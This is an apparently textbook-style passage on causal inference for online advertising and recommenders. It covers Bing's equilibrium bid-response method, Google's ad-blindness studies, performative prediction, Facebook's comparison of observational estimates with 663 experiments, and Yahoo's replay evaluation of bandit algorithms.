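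*Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) uses lower bounds to shortlist reserve-price policies for testing. Shekhar and Howard recomputed payments in public auction logs from the bidding platform iPinYou under 19 reserve policies and narrowed these to two. Even a large log can hold little evidence for choosing between similar reserves, because their results differ mainly in auctions where the highest bid falls near them. The leading policy raised payments by 47.7%, with a lower bound of 40.7% after allowing for the number of policies compared. When they applied it unchanged to a later season, the increase was 43.9%. Shekhar and Howard assume throughout that every advertiser would have made the same bids under the higher reserves, so they treat the result as grounds for a live experiment, not a launch.

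## Predicting how a system settles after users and advertisers adapt

A higher reserve price that looks profitable when estimated from old bids may earn less once advertisers have seen their bills. They can lower their bids, raise them to keep a prominent position, or spend the money elsewhere. Users who see better or worse ads gradually change how often they click on ads. These reactions take weeks, and the page-level estimates from Bing's logs don't include them.

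One remedy is a larger structural model in which the ads shown today affect the user's goodwill tomorrow. Bottou and colleagues consider this feasible for all the auctions in one user's half-hour session but practically impossible for several weeks of auctions. They propose instead to calculate only the market's new equilibrium, ignoring how the market reaches it.

### Small changes to a market in equilibrium

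The quasi-static method comes from physics. If a piston compresses a gas slowly enough, the gas is in equilibrium at every moment, and a physicist can calculate its final state without describing any turbulence. Bottou and colleagues likewise imagine that Bing changes a setting $\theta$ so slowly that advertisers have always finished adjusting their bids. They then ask how the system would have performed during data collection if $\theta$ had been slightly different and the market had already settled.

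The calculation starts from what an advertiser wants. Let $V_a$ be the value of a click to advertiser $a$, $Y_a$ its expected number of clicks and $Z_a$ its expected cost. Clicks and cost depend on the setting and on everyone's bids $b$. The advertiser's utility is

$$U_a = V_a\,Y_a(\theta,b) - Z_a(\theta,b).$$

A rational advertiser chooses the bid $b_a$ that maximises this. Write $Y_a'$ and $Z_a'$ for the rates at which its clicks and costs rise with its own bid. At the best bid, a tiny increase brings in clicks worth exactly what they cost, which is the first-order condition:

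$$V_a\,Y_a' = Z_a'.$$

The derivatives exist only if the auction responds smoothly to bids. In an ordinary auction, an extra cent usually changes nothing unless it lifts the ad past a rival. With random noise in the scores, an extra cent slightly raises the probability of passing the rival, so expected clicks rise smoothly with the bid.

Bing can estimate the derivatives by randomly varying its own click estimates. Ideally it would vary the bids, but it can't charge advertisers for bids they did not make. Multiplying a click estimate by 1.1 has the same effect on the rank-score as multiplying the bid by 1.1. Bing can therefore charge prices based on the altered estimates, then analyse the pages as if the bids had varied, using importance weighting and recalculating the prices for those bids.

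Suppose the estimates for one advertiser are 100 clicks and \$150 per dollar of bid. A bid one cent higher would then bring one more click and cost \$1.50 more. If the advertiser has chosen its bid well, a click must be worth \$1.50 to it:

$$V_a = \frac{Z_a'}{Y_a'} = \frac{150}{100} = 1.50.$$

(Bottou and colleagues print this ratio upside down. That would give 0.67 clicks per dollar, which is not a value per click.)

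Now suppose Bing raises the reserve by 1%, and at the old bid the two rates become 104 clicks and \$154. The extra clicks are worth $104 \times 1.50 = \$156$, which is \$2 more than they cost, so the advertiser gains by bidding higher. If each cent added to the bid narrows this gap by \$1, the advertiser will raise the bid by two cents. Suppose also that the ad would lose 5 clicks under the higher reserve if the bid stayed the same. The two-cent increase recovers 2 of them, so the ad loses 3 clicks after the market settles, compared with 5 in a page-level estimate.

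With many advertisers, each one's best bid depends on all the others, and the engineers have to solve for all the responses together. Let $G_a = V_a\,Y_a' - Z_a'$ be the gap between what the extra clicks are worth and what they cost, which is zero at the best bid. After a small change in the setting, the bids have to move until every gap is zero again, which gives one linear equation per advertiser:

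$$
\frac{\partial G_a}{\partial\theta}\,d\theta + \sum_k \frac{\partial G_a}{\partial b_k}\,db_k = 0 .
$$

In the example, $G_a$ rises by 2 for each 1% on the reserve and falls by 100 for each dollar on the bid, so the bid rises by \$0.02. Solving the equations gives a response rate $r_k = db_k/d\theta$ for every advertiser $k$, and the full effect on any metric $Y$ is the direct effect plus the effect of the new bids:

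$$\frac{dY}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial\theta} + \sum_k r_k\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial b_k} .$$

This analysis assumes that advertisers know how clicks and costs respond to their bids. Bottou and colleagues doubt that advertisers know this perfectly, but argue that after a long stable period the most active ones will have tried small variations and kept the best bid they found, which is enough for the first-order condition to hold.

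Less active advertisers are harder to model. If a bid is too low for the ad ever to appear, there is no data for estimating the value of a click, and if the ad appears rarely, the estimate is very noisy. Pooling similar advertisers reduces the noise, but the formula leaves out companies that did not bid before and might start.

Some advertisers bid extremely high to win every auction and count on the pricing rule to keep the cost reasonable. Small changes to such a bid have no effect, so both derivatives are zero and the ratio is undefined. A cap on bids would make these advertisers respond again but would give only a lower bound on what they are willing to pay.

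The linear system can also come close to having no unique solution, and small errors in the estimates then produce very large predicted bid changes. According to Bottou and colleagues, this happens when no bid gives advertisers a satisfactory return. Such an advertiser might leave, a decision the model does not cover.

Even where the equations are well behaved, they describe only very small changes, so they can't predict what doubling the reserves would do. Engineers could make many small changes and measure after each, but they would have to wait for the market to settle every time. Bottou and colleagues report no trial of the method at Bing. They sketch how to extend it to users' willingness to visit and click, and write that the programme has "not yet been fully realized".

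Economists have since developed a similar idea for other markets. In *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, Wager and Xu (2019) consider how a platform could estimate how many more drivers would work if it paid them more. If it doubles the pay of a random half, those drivers work more and take customers from the other half, so the comparison is misleading. Wager and Xu instead raise or lower each driver's pay by a random amount too small to disturb the market. This shows how one driver responds when everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Because drivers affect one another only through their total supply, a simple model of how that supply affects each driver's work can then convert this response into the effect of a small pay rise for all.

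*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) extends this to markets with prices. An ordinary randomised trial can estimate the direct effect of a treatment at current prices, but not the indirect effect. The indirect effect depends on how far the treatment shifts demand relative to supply, how far prices must move in response, and how the outcome depends on prices. Small random changes to individual fees make it possible to estimate the price responses needed to calculate it.

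These methods are also limited to small changes. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) concludes that, even under strong assumptions, the data identify only the effects of small policy changes, and that predictions for larger ones require extrapolation. Estimates for small changes can still be used to check a model of the whole market, because a correct model should reproduce them.

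### How Google measured what users learn about ads

Advertisers adjust their bids deliberately, whereas users may never notice that they have started to ignore ads. An experiment can measure this change of habit directly if it runs long enough, but results from the first weeks can mislead. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but in the long run more of them leave.

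Google studied how users of its search pages become less likely to click on ads ("ads blindness") or more likely to ("sightedness"). In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why measuring this learning takes more than showing one group of users the changed ads for months and comparing them with everyone else. The difference between the groups mixes the immediate effect of the different ads with the learned change in behaviour. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which fluctuates with the season and with other updates to the system. They found it basically impossible to correct for those fluctuations with a model.

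They separated the two effects by showing the same ads to people with different histories. Write $Y(s,h)$ for the click rate when people who are used to ads of type $h$ see ads of type $s$, where A is the old system and B the new one. The difference after several months is then

$$
Y(B,B)-Y(A,A) = \underbrace{Y(B,A)-Y(A,A)}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{Y(B,B)-Y(B,A)}_{\text{learned effect}} .
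$$

To measure the learned effect, Google needed people who were used to A but were seeing B. It kept a large pool of users on A and each day gave B to a new random sample from the pool, for that day only. (Google identified users by browser cookies, so the experimental unit was a cookie.) On any day, this sample and the long-term B group saw the same system, so any systematic difference between them came from their histories.

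Suppose 8% of searches on A lead to an ad click, and B shows more ads. If the rate is 10% in the daily sample and 9.2% in the long-term B group, the immediate effect is +2 percentage points and the learned effect is −0.8 points.

In a simpler version, Google switched the B group back to A at the end of the trial and compared it with the people who had been on A throughout. This also isolates the effect of the groups' different histories, but the result comes only after the treatment period, which can last months. With the daily samples, the team could measure the learning during the trial.

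Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' tendency to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves with the same learning rate:

$$L(t) \approx L_\infty\,(1-e^{-t/\tau}).$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the final learned effect and $\tau$ sets the speed. If $\tau$ were 60 days, a three-month study would capture 78% of the final effect, and the team could extrapolate the rest. The main driver was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same experiments, measures quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to.

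The team then built models to predict the learned effect from short-term measurements, so that engineers did not have to wait three months for every decision. Each long-term study supplied only one data point, so there was very little data to fit, and several studies tested similar changes. The models worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ad system, but changes to the page design were much harder to predict.

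Google used the results to change its auction's ranking function in 2011, adding the long-term effect of showing an ad. It also used them to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. These studies randomised users, so they could not measure how advertisers would respond.

Internal Google slides, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released as a trial exhibit, describe the adjusted score as the bid times the estimated click probability, minus a "blindness" cost. They also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which raised reserves and sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue relative to traffic fell at first and recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. An ordinary A/B test lasting a few weeks would have shown a loss.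 According to the slides, Google can predict blindness for "small variations" of the short-term metrics, which is close to the limit on the quasi-static method.

Three months may be too short for other outcomes. The music service Pandora kept groups of listeners on different numbers of ads for 21 months, and *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports that their sensitivity to ads was three times what a month-long experiment would have found. Listeners given more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and more of them quit. More of them also paid for the ad-free version, so listening time alone would overstate Pandora's loss.

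### Performative prediction

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

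They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after the organisation deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. In causal terms, this is the distribution under the intervention $do(\theta)$. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $Z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

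A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model satisfies a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here the data stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. No other model does better on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining returns the same model. But another model would produce different data, and it might do better on that data than the stable model does on its own.

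Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, restated here as a lending example. A bank divides applicants into a risky and a safe group. Its model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for the risky group and $0.5-\theta$ for the safe group. Because the bank sets interest rates according to these predictions, the actual default rates are $0.7+0.2\,\theta$ and $0.3-0.2\,\theta$.

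If the bank begins by treating everyone alike, 70% of the risky group default, and a model trained on those data has $\theta = 0.2$. After the bank deploys it, the higher interest rate pushes defaults to 74%. Retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$, then 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% default. The optimal value is larger:

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Mean squared error |
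|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If $\mu$ is the original difference from 50% and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the influence (both 0.2 here), the stable value is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has the smallest error, because extreme predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The bank would gain accuracy by causing more of its risky customers to default. The model is optimal only for the chosen loss, so a bank that cares about repayment needs a loss that includes it.

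Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. How close depends on how strongly the model influences the data, however, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

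A stable model's errors are hard to detect from the data logged while it is in use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. In medicine this could hide a serious error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses models that predict whether a patient will die. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. If doctors always follow the model, the records contain no similar patients whose treatment continued (a lack of overlap). To find out whether the model was right, someone would have to vary the decisions or know from other evidence what the treatment does.

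The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. This may not hold, since Google's learning curves show that the same ads got different click rates from users with different histories. We can still interpret $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the distribution after everyone has adapted, but then a company has to wait until then before it retrains or measures anything.

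### Reordering search results in people's browsers

How strongly a real system influences its own data has to be measured. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this for search engines without help from the companies. They wanted to estimate "performative power", the average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by switching to the most influential of a given set of alternatives. Their motivation was the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

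The experiment used a browser extension that could rearrange the search results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice, and a repeated search got the same arrangement. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

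Moving the top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, a relative drop of about 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of events where a shopping box was present, moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%. The experiment supports the Commission's claim that arrangement can redirect a lot of traffic, though the 66% figure comes from a small part of the data.

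In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. An engine that ranked results by raw clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. The randomised swaps could reveal more than that engine's click log. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, which suggests that Google's order reflects relevance to some extent.

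Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explicitly rely on the isolation assumption, so they kept the changes mild so that one altered page would not affect how people used the next. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The small swaps avoided this problem, but they measure only the immediate response of people who still trust the usual ranking. If a search engine demoted good results permanently, users might learn to look further down the page or go elsewhere, and the loss of clicks could shrink or grow.

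## Testing log-based estimates against 663 advertising experiments at Facebook

Bing's engineers could predict the effects of a change from logs because they had randomised the auction. Most advertisers have only the record of an ordinary campaign, in which some people saw the ad and others did not. To estimate how many extra purchases the ad caused, analysts compare the two groups and adjust for the recorded differences between them. *Evaluating Online Ad Campaigns in a Pipeline* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2010) proposed a way for Google to do this without experiments and supported it with simulations. But whoever designs a simulation chooses how people come to see the ad, which the analyst of a real campaign doesn't know.

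A harder test is to take a campaign that was also a randomised experiment, set the control group aside, and check whether adjustment gives the same answer as the experiment. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this with 15 campaigns at Facebook. According to *Display Ad Measurement Using Observational Data* (Tunuguntla, 2022), the estimates were off by at least a factor of three for more than half of them. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the test with 663 experiments and far more data about each user.

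### Why ad delivery confounds the comparison

Facebook holds an auction for each opportunity to show an ad. An ad's score depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. An ad for running shoes therefore tends to win when Facebook's models predict that the user will buy running shoes, and some of those users would have bought them anyway. People also have to visit Facebook to see the ad, and those who visit often tend to do more online generally, including shopping. For both reasons, users who saw the ad would buy more than users who didn't, even if the ad had no effect.

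Facebook's experiments avoid this by randomly assigning the campaign's target audience to a test group or a control group. The ad enters auctions for both groups, but when it wins for a control user, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead, so the control user sees what would have appeared if the campaign had not existed.

The 663 experiments started between November 2019 and March 2020 in the United States, and each had at least a million users in the test group. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million users, 90% of them in the test group, and about 77% of the test group saw the ad at least once. The data contain about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations. Many advertisers measured several outcomes, such as viewing a page, adding an item to a basket and buying it, so there were 1,673 effects to estimate.

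Gordon and colleagues report the effects as lift. This is the increase in the conversion rate of exposed users, as a percentage of the rate they would have had without the ad. If $\tau$ is the ad's average effect on exposed users and $\bar Y_1$ is their actual conversion rate, then

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\tau}{\bar Y_1 - \tau}.$$

Suppose 1.045% of the test group and 1.000% of the control group bought the shoes. The difference of 0.045 percentage points is an average over the whole test group. Only the 75% who saw the ad could respond to it, so the ad raised their purchase rate by $0.045/0.75 = 0.06$ percentage points. If 1.26% of them bought the shoes, 1.20% would have done so without the ad, and the lift is $0.06/1.20 = 5\%$.

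An advertiser without a control group has to compare exposed people with the unexposed part of the audience. If only 0.40% of the unexposed people bought the shoes, the estimated lift would be $(1.26-0.40)/0.40 = 215\%$. Gordon and colleagues recreated this situation by discarding the control groups and trying to recover the true lift from the test groups alone.

### Adjusting for 5,000 features

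The data included over 5,000 features for each user. Among them were age, devices, interests, activity on Facebook, up to a month of earlier conversions with the same advertiser, and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to convert. Hardly any two users share all of these values, so users can't be split into matching groups the way the doctors' kidney stone data could be split by a single variable.

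The propensity score reduces the features to one number, the probability that a user with those features sees the ad. If comparing users with identical features would remove the confounding, comparing users with identical scores does so too. The first method, stratified propensity score matching, has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict from the features who saw the ad.
2. Sort the users by predicted probability into 100 strata.
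3. Within each stratum, subtract the conversion rate of the unexposed users from that of the exposed users.
4. Average these differences, weighting each stratum by its share of the exposed users.

To illustrate the calculation with two strata, suppose half of the test group had a 90% chance of seeing the shoe ad and the other half had a 60% chance.

| Chance of seeing the ad | Share of all exposed users | Purchase rate of unexposed users |
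|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.80% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.30% |

The estimated purchase rate without the ad is $0.6\times0.80 + 0.4\times0.30 = 0.60\%$, which gives a lift of 110%. This is closer than 215% to the true lift of 5%, but it is still much too high because, in this example, exposed users would have bought more than unexposed users in the same stratum even without the ad.

The second method, double machine learning, also models the purchases. It divides the users at random into three parts and trains two neural networks on two of them. One network estimates the propensity score $e(X)$ from the features $X$. The other predicts conversions from the features and from whether the user saw the ad, and its prediction for a user who did not see it is $g(0,X)$. The analyst then applies both networks to the third part. With $W=1$ for exposed users, $W=0$ for unexposed users, and $N_1$ for the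 number of exposed users, the estimate is

$$
\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_i \left[W_i-(1-W_i)\,\frac{e(X_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\right]\bigl(Y_i-g(0,X_i)\bigr).
$$

The gap between actual and predicted purchases contains the model's error for all users and, for exposed users, the ad's effect as well. The analyst weights the unexposed users to resemble the exposed ones, then subtracts their average gap from that of the exposed users, which leaves the effect. In the shoe example, each unexposed user with a 90% chance of exposure counts nine times, and each with a 60% chance counts one and a half times. These two groups of unexposed users make up 5% and 20% of the test group, so their weighted numbers are in the ratio 45 to 30, the same ratio as among exposed users. The analyst repeats the procedure until each part of the data has served as the third part once, then averages the results.

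(The formula in *Close Enough?* has $g(W,X)$ in place of $g(0,X)$. That must be a slip, because it would subtract the ad's effect from the exposed users' purchases.)

Using separate users for training and estimation prevents noise that the networks memorised from being treated as a pattern. Combining the two models works much like the doubly robust estimator at Bing, except that here the analyst has to estimate the weights.

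Both methods need overlap, which Gordon and colleagues consider plausible here. Two otherwise identical users can differ in exposure because one is hiking without a signal, because the advertiser's daily budget has run out, or because one stops scrolling just before the ad. Both methods also need unconfoundedness:

$$\bigl(Y(0),Y(1)\bigr) \perp W \mid X.$$

Here $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are what a user would do without and with the ad. The condition is that, among users with the same recorded features, those who saw the ad and those who didn't would be equally likely to buy if both groups saw it or if neither did. The log can't confirm this because it doesn't record what exposed users would have done without the ad.

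### How far the estimates missed

These are the median lifts in the version of *Close Enough?* dated 21 September 2022:

| Purchase stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (such as page views) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle (such as adding to a basket) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late (such as purchases) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The abstract in the journal *Marketing Science* has the same figures. The abstract on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, which lists the paper as *Close Enough?* (2023), gives experimental medians of 28%, 19% and 6%.

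Adjustment removed some of the confounding. Both methods gave estimates closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users did in about four out of five cases. But the stratified estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one in 89% of cases, and the double machine learning estimate in 75%.

The errors were too irregular for advertisers to correct by dividing every estimate by a fixed number, such as three. Among late-stage outcomes with a true lift of around 4%, the middle half of the estimates from double machine learning ran from −62% to 41%, so many of those advertisers would have concluded that their ads drove customers away.

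Sampling error explains little of these errors. In the shoe example, an experiment of the median size would estimate the 5% lift with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With a tenth as many users, the standard error would be about 4.5 points and the experiment could easily miss the effect, but a larger experiment solves this problem.

The stratified estimate from the same campaign would be 110%, with a standard error of about 3 points. With a hundred times as many users, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be 110%. Adding users without recording more features does not correct the estimate, because the users still differ in something the log does not contain. A confidence interval from such a log accounts for sampling error but not for confounding.

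### The missing auction records

Gordon and colleagues believe this is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". The features describe users, but Facebook decides who sees an ad one auction at a time. To model exposure properly, an analyst would need to know what determined whether the ad entered each auction, whether it won, and whether it appeared on the user's screen.

Facebook recorded most of the user features on the Sunday before the campaign began. It recorded its estimate of the user's conversion probability only when it first considered showing them the ad. Suppose someone takes up running in the second week. Their browsing changes, Facebook raises its estimate, the ad starts winning auctions, and they buy shoes that they would have bought anyway. The features in the analyst's data don't distinguish this person from someone who never took up running.

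Platforms rarely keep the auction records. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and they doubt that better ad measurement would justify the cost of storing the data. They had no such records, even for a few campaigns, so they couldn't test their diagnosis, which remains a plausible conjecture. Users may also differ in ways that no auction record would reveal.

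Both methods had smaller relative errors in prospecting campaigns, which are aimed at new customers, than in campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when few people would have converted without the ad, because fewer conversions could then be mistaken for its effect. A larger share of unexposed users reduced errors too, because it gave the models more people to compare with the exposed ones. Even in these favourable cases the average error remained high, so an advertiser could not use these characteristics to decide when to skip an experiment.

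### Cases where adjustment came closer

Adjustment has worked much better for another question at Facebook. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to have similar interests, so many people would have shared the link anyway. In the experiment, Facebook hid such posts from a small random sample of users. People shared the link 0.130% of the time if they saw the friend's post and 0.019% of the time if Facebook had hidden it, so seeing the post made them 6.8 times as likely to share.

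Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with ordinary users who had not seen the post, and stratified by propensity score using different sets of features:

| Features used for adjustment | Estimated increase in sharing |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5-fold |
| Demographics and general activity on Facebook | 20.0-fold |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6-fold |
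| Demographics and general activity, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8-fold |
| All of these | 7.4-fold |
| *Randomised experiment* | *6.8-fold* |

The full model removed 97% of the bias, and its estimate did not differ significantly from the experiment's. One well-chosen variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed more of the bias than thousands of others. It measures the confounder, interest in that website, almost directly. For websites that few people had shared before, this variable was nearly always zero, and all the adjusted estimates remained about equally biased. The method is therefore least reliable for new products and new behaviour.

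Gordon and colleagues had a similar variable, earlier conversions with the same advertiser, but adjusting for it was not enough. One reason may be that ad delivery keeps responding to what users do during the campaign. Another is that an adjustment good enough for measuring a large effect can be useless for a small one. Eckles and Bakshy's best model underestimated the sharing rate without the friend's post by about 9%, which hardly matters when the true increase is nearly sevenfold. In the shoe campaign, the same error would put the purchase rate without the ad at about 1.09% instead of 1.20%, and the estimated lift would be 15% instead of 5%.

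Tunuguntla estimated the effect of an advertiser's bids instead of the effect of exposure to its ads, so that the log would contain the confounders. In the auctions for display ads on other websites, whether a user sees an ad depends partly on rival bids, which may reflect information that the advertiser lacks. But an algorithm sets the advertiser's own bids, and the advertiser can log everything that the algorithm uses. To measure the effect of the bids, Tunuguntla estimated how many people would have converted if the advertiser had bid zero in every auction.

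Lost auctions show what happens after a zero bid, so overlap need not fail even if the algorithm never bids zero. If the advertiser bids \$2 and loses, a bid of zero would also have lost, and the user would have seen the same page. Tunuguntla used the lost auctions to train a model that follows each user from auction to auction, so that it can account for changes during the campaign.

The estimated lift was within 6% of the result of a randomised experiment. This is encouraging, but it comes from one campaign, and the experiment was imprecise. The two estimates differed by 0.31 standard errors, so if the gap was close to 6%, the standard error was about a fifth of the lift, and a much worse estimate could also have passed the test. The method's use of lost auctions also makes rival bids a possible source of bias again. An advertiser loses more often when rivals bid high, and rivals may bid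 high because they know the user is about to buy. The estimate is sound only if rival bids contain no information about the user beyond what the advertiser has logged.

### Predicting untested campaigns from past experiments

The 663 experiments can also be used as training data. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer train a model to predict a campaign's effect from its summary statistics, using each past experiment as one example. They then apply the model to campaigns that had no control group. Their data cover 2,226 effects from a larger set of Facebook experiments in the same period.

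The most useful statistic was the number of last-click conversions, meaning purchases within seven days of a click on the ad. Advertisers often treat this number as the effect of the ad, although some of the people who clicked would have bought anyway. On average, the number was 1.2 times the true effect in e-commerce and 2.0 times in travel. A model trained on enough experiments can learn to estimate that 1,000 last-click conversions correspond to about 830 extra purchases for an online shop and 500 for a travel company.

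Confounding in the click count is not a problem here, because the experiments measure the true effects and the count only helps to predict them. But the confounding must distort the counts for new campaigns in the same way as for past ones. The untested campaigns must therefore resemble the tested ones, and the relation between the statistics and the effect must stay the same.

Under these conditions, the model's predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar ($R^2 = 0.88$), compared with 19% for the raw last-click count. The model improved decisions less. If an advertiser keeps every campaign whose effect per dollar exceeds some threshold, decisions based on the model differ from those based on the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for decisions based on the last-click count.

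Amazon now uses a version of this method to divide the credit for a sale among the ads a customer saw. In *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025) justify the use of experiments by citing the median relative errors of 488% to 948% in *Close Enough?*. The success at Facebook may not carry over to every platform. Gordon and colleagues warn that clicks on search ads are a poorer guide, because people who search for a product often already intend to buy it.

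More data helps this method, provided that it consists of more experiments. With 50 effects to learn from, $R^2$ was 0.37, and with 1,600 it was 0.81. The kind of experiment matters as well. Gordon and colleagues tested the model on one type of campaign after training it either on the same type or only on others:

| Campaigns to predict | $R^2$, trained on the same type | $R^2$, trained on other types |
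|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Started in 2020 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The figure for small advertisers comes from only 55 effects. The result for 2020 is more worrying, because the model had learned from campaigns that started in the last two months of 2019. A platform that relies on such predictions has to keep running new experiments on a sample of campaigns that it chooses itself, to check whether results from the old experiments still apply.

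## Comparing recommendation algorithms with old logs and live tests

Engineers who run a recommender usually have more candidate algorithms than they can test live. In 2010, researchers at Yahoo published a simple way to compare candidates on old data. The method needs a log in which the site picked some of its recommendations at random.

### Matching random choices on Yahoo's front page

The most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page featured one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) treats the choice of article as a contextual bandit problem. In such a problem, an algorithm sees some information about a visitor, picks one of several options, and finds out only how the visitor responded to that option. In May 2009, Yahoo set aside a random sample of visits and featured a randomly chosen article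 on each. One week provided about 36 million such visits for testing.

To evaluate a new algorithm, a program goes through these visits in order:

1. It gives the algorithm the information about the visitor and the available articles, and the algorithm picks one.
2. If Yahoo had shown that same article, the program keeps the visit, records whether the visitor clicked, and lets the algorithm learn from the result.
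3. If Yahoo had shown a different article, the program discards the visit and leaves the algorithm as it was.

The estimated click rate is the number of clicks on the kept visits divided by the number of kept visits.

Suppose the pool holds $K$ articles. Whichever one the new algorithm picks, the chance that Yahoo had shown it is $1/K$. This chance is the same for every visitor, so the kept visits are a random sample of all visits, and on each of them the visitor saw what the algorithm would have shown. Write $\pi(x)$ for the algorithm's pick for visitor $x$, and $r(x,a)$ for the probability that this visitor clicks on article $a$. Then

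$$
\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{click}\times\text{kept}]}{P(\text{kept})} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,\pi(x))\,]}{\tfrac{1}{K}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,\pi(x))\,],
$$

which is the click rate the algorithm would have had live.

For an algorithm that never changes, matching is importance weighting with a weight of $K$ for every match and zero for everything else. But matching also works for an algorithm that learns during the test. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, if the set of articles is fixed and visits are independent, any sequence of visits, picks and clicks is exactly as probable in the replay as in live operation. Li, Chu and colleagues also compared replays with live tests of several algorithms at Yahoo and found the replays accurate. Yahoo's pool of articles kept changing,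 but in practice the estimates remained stable.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Li and colleagues warn that for some learning algorithms, a longer log does not make the estimate more accurate. For example, an algorithm might settle permanently on the first article to get a click. Its performance then depends on early luck, and one pass through the log gives only one outcome, however long the log is.

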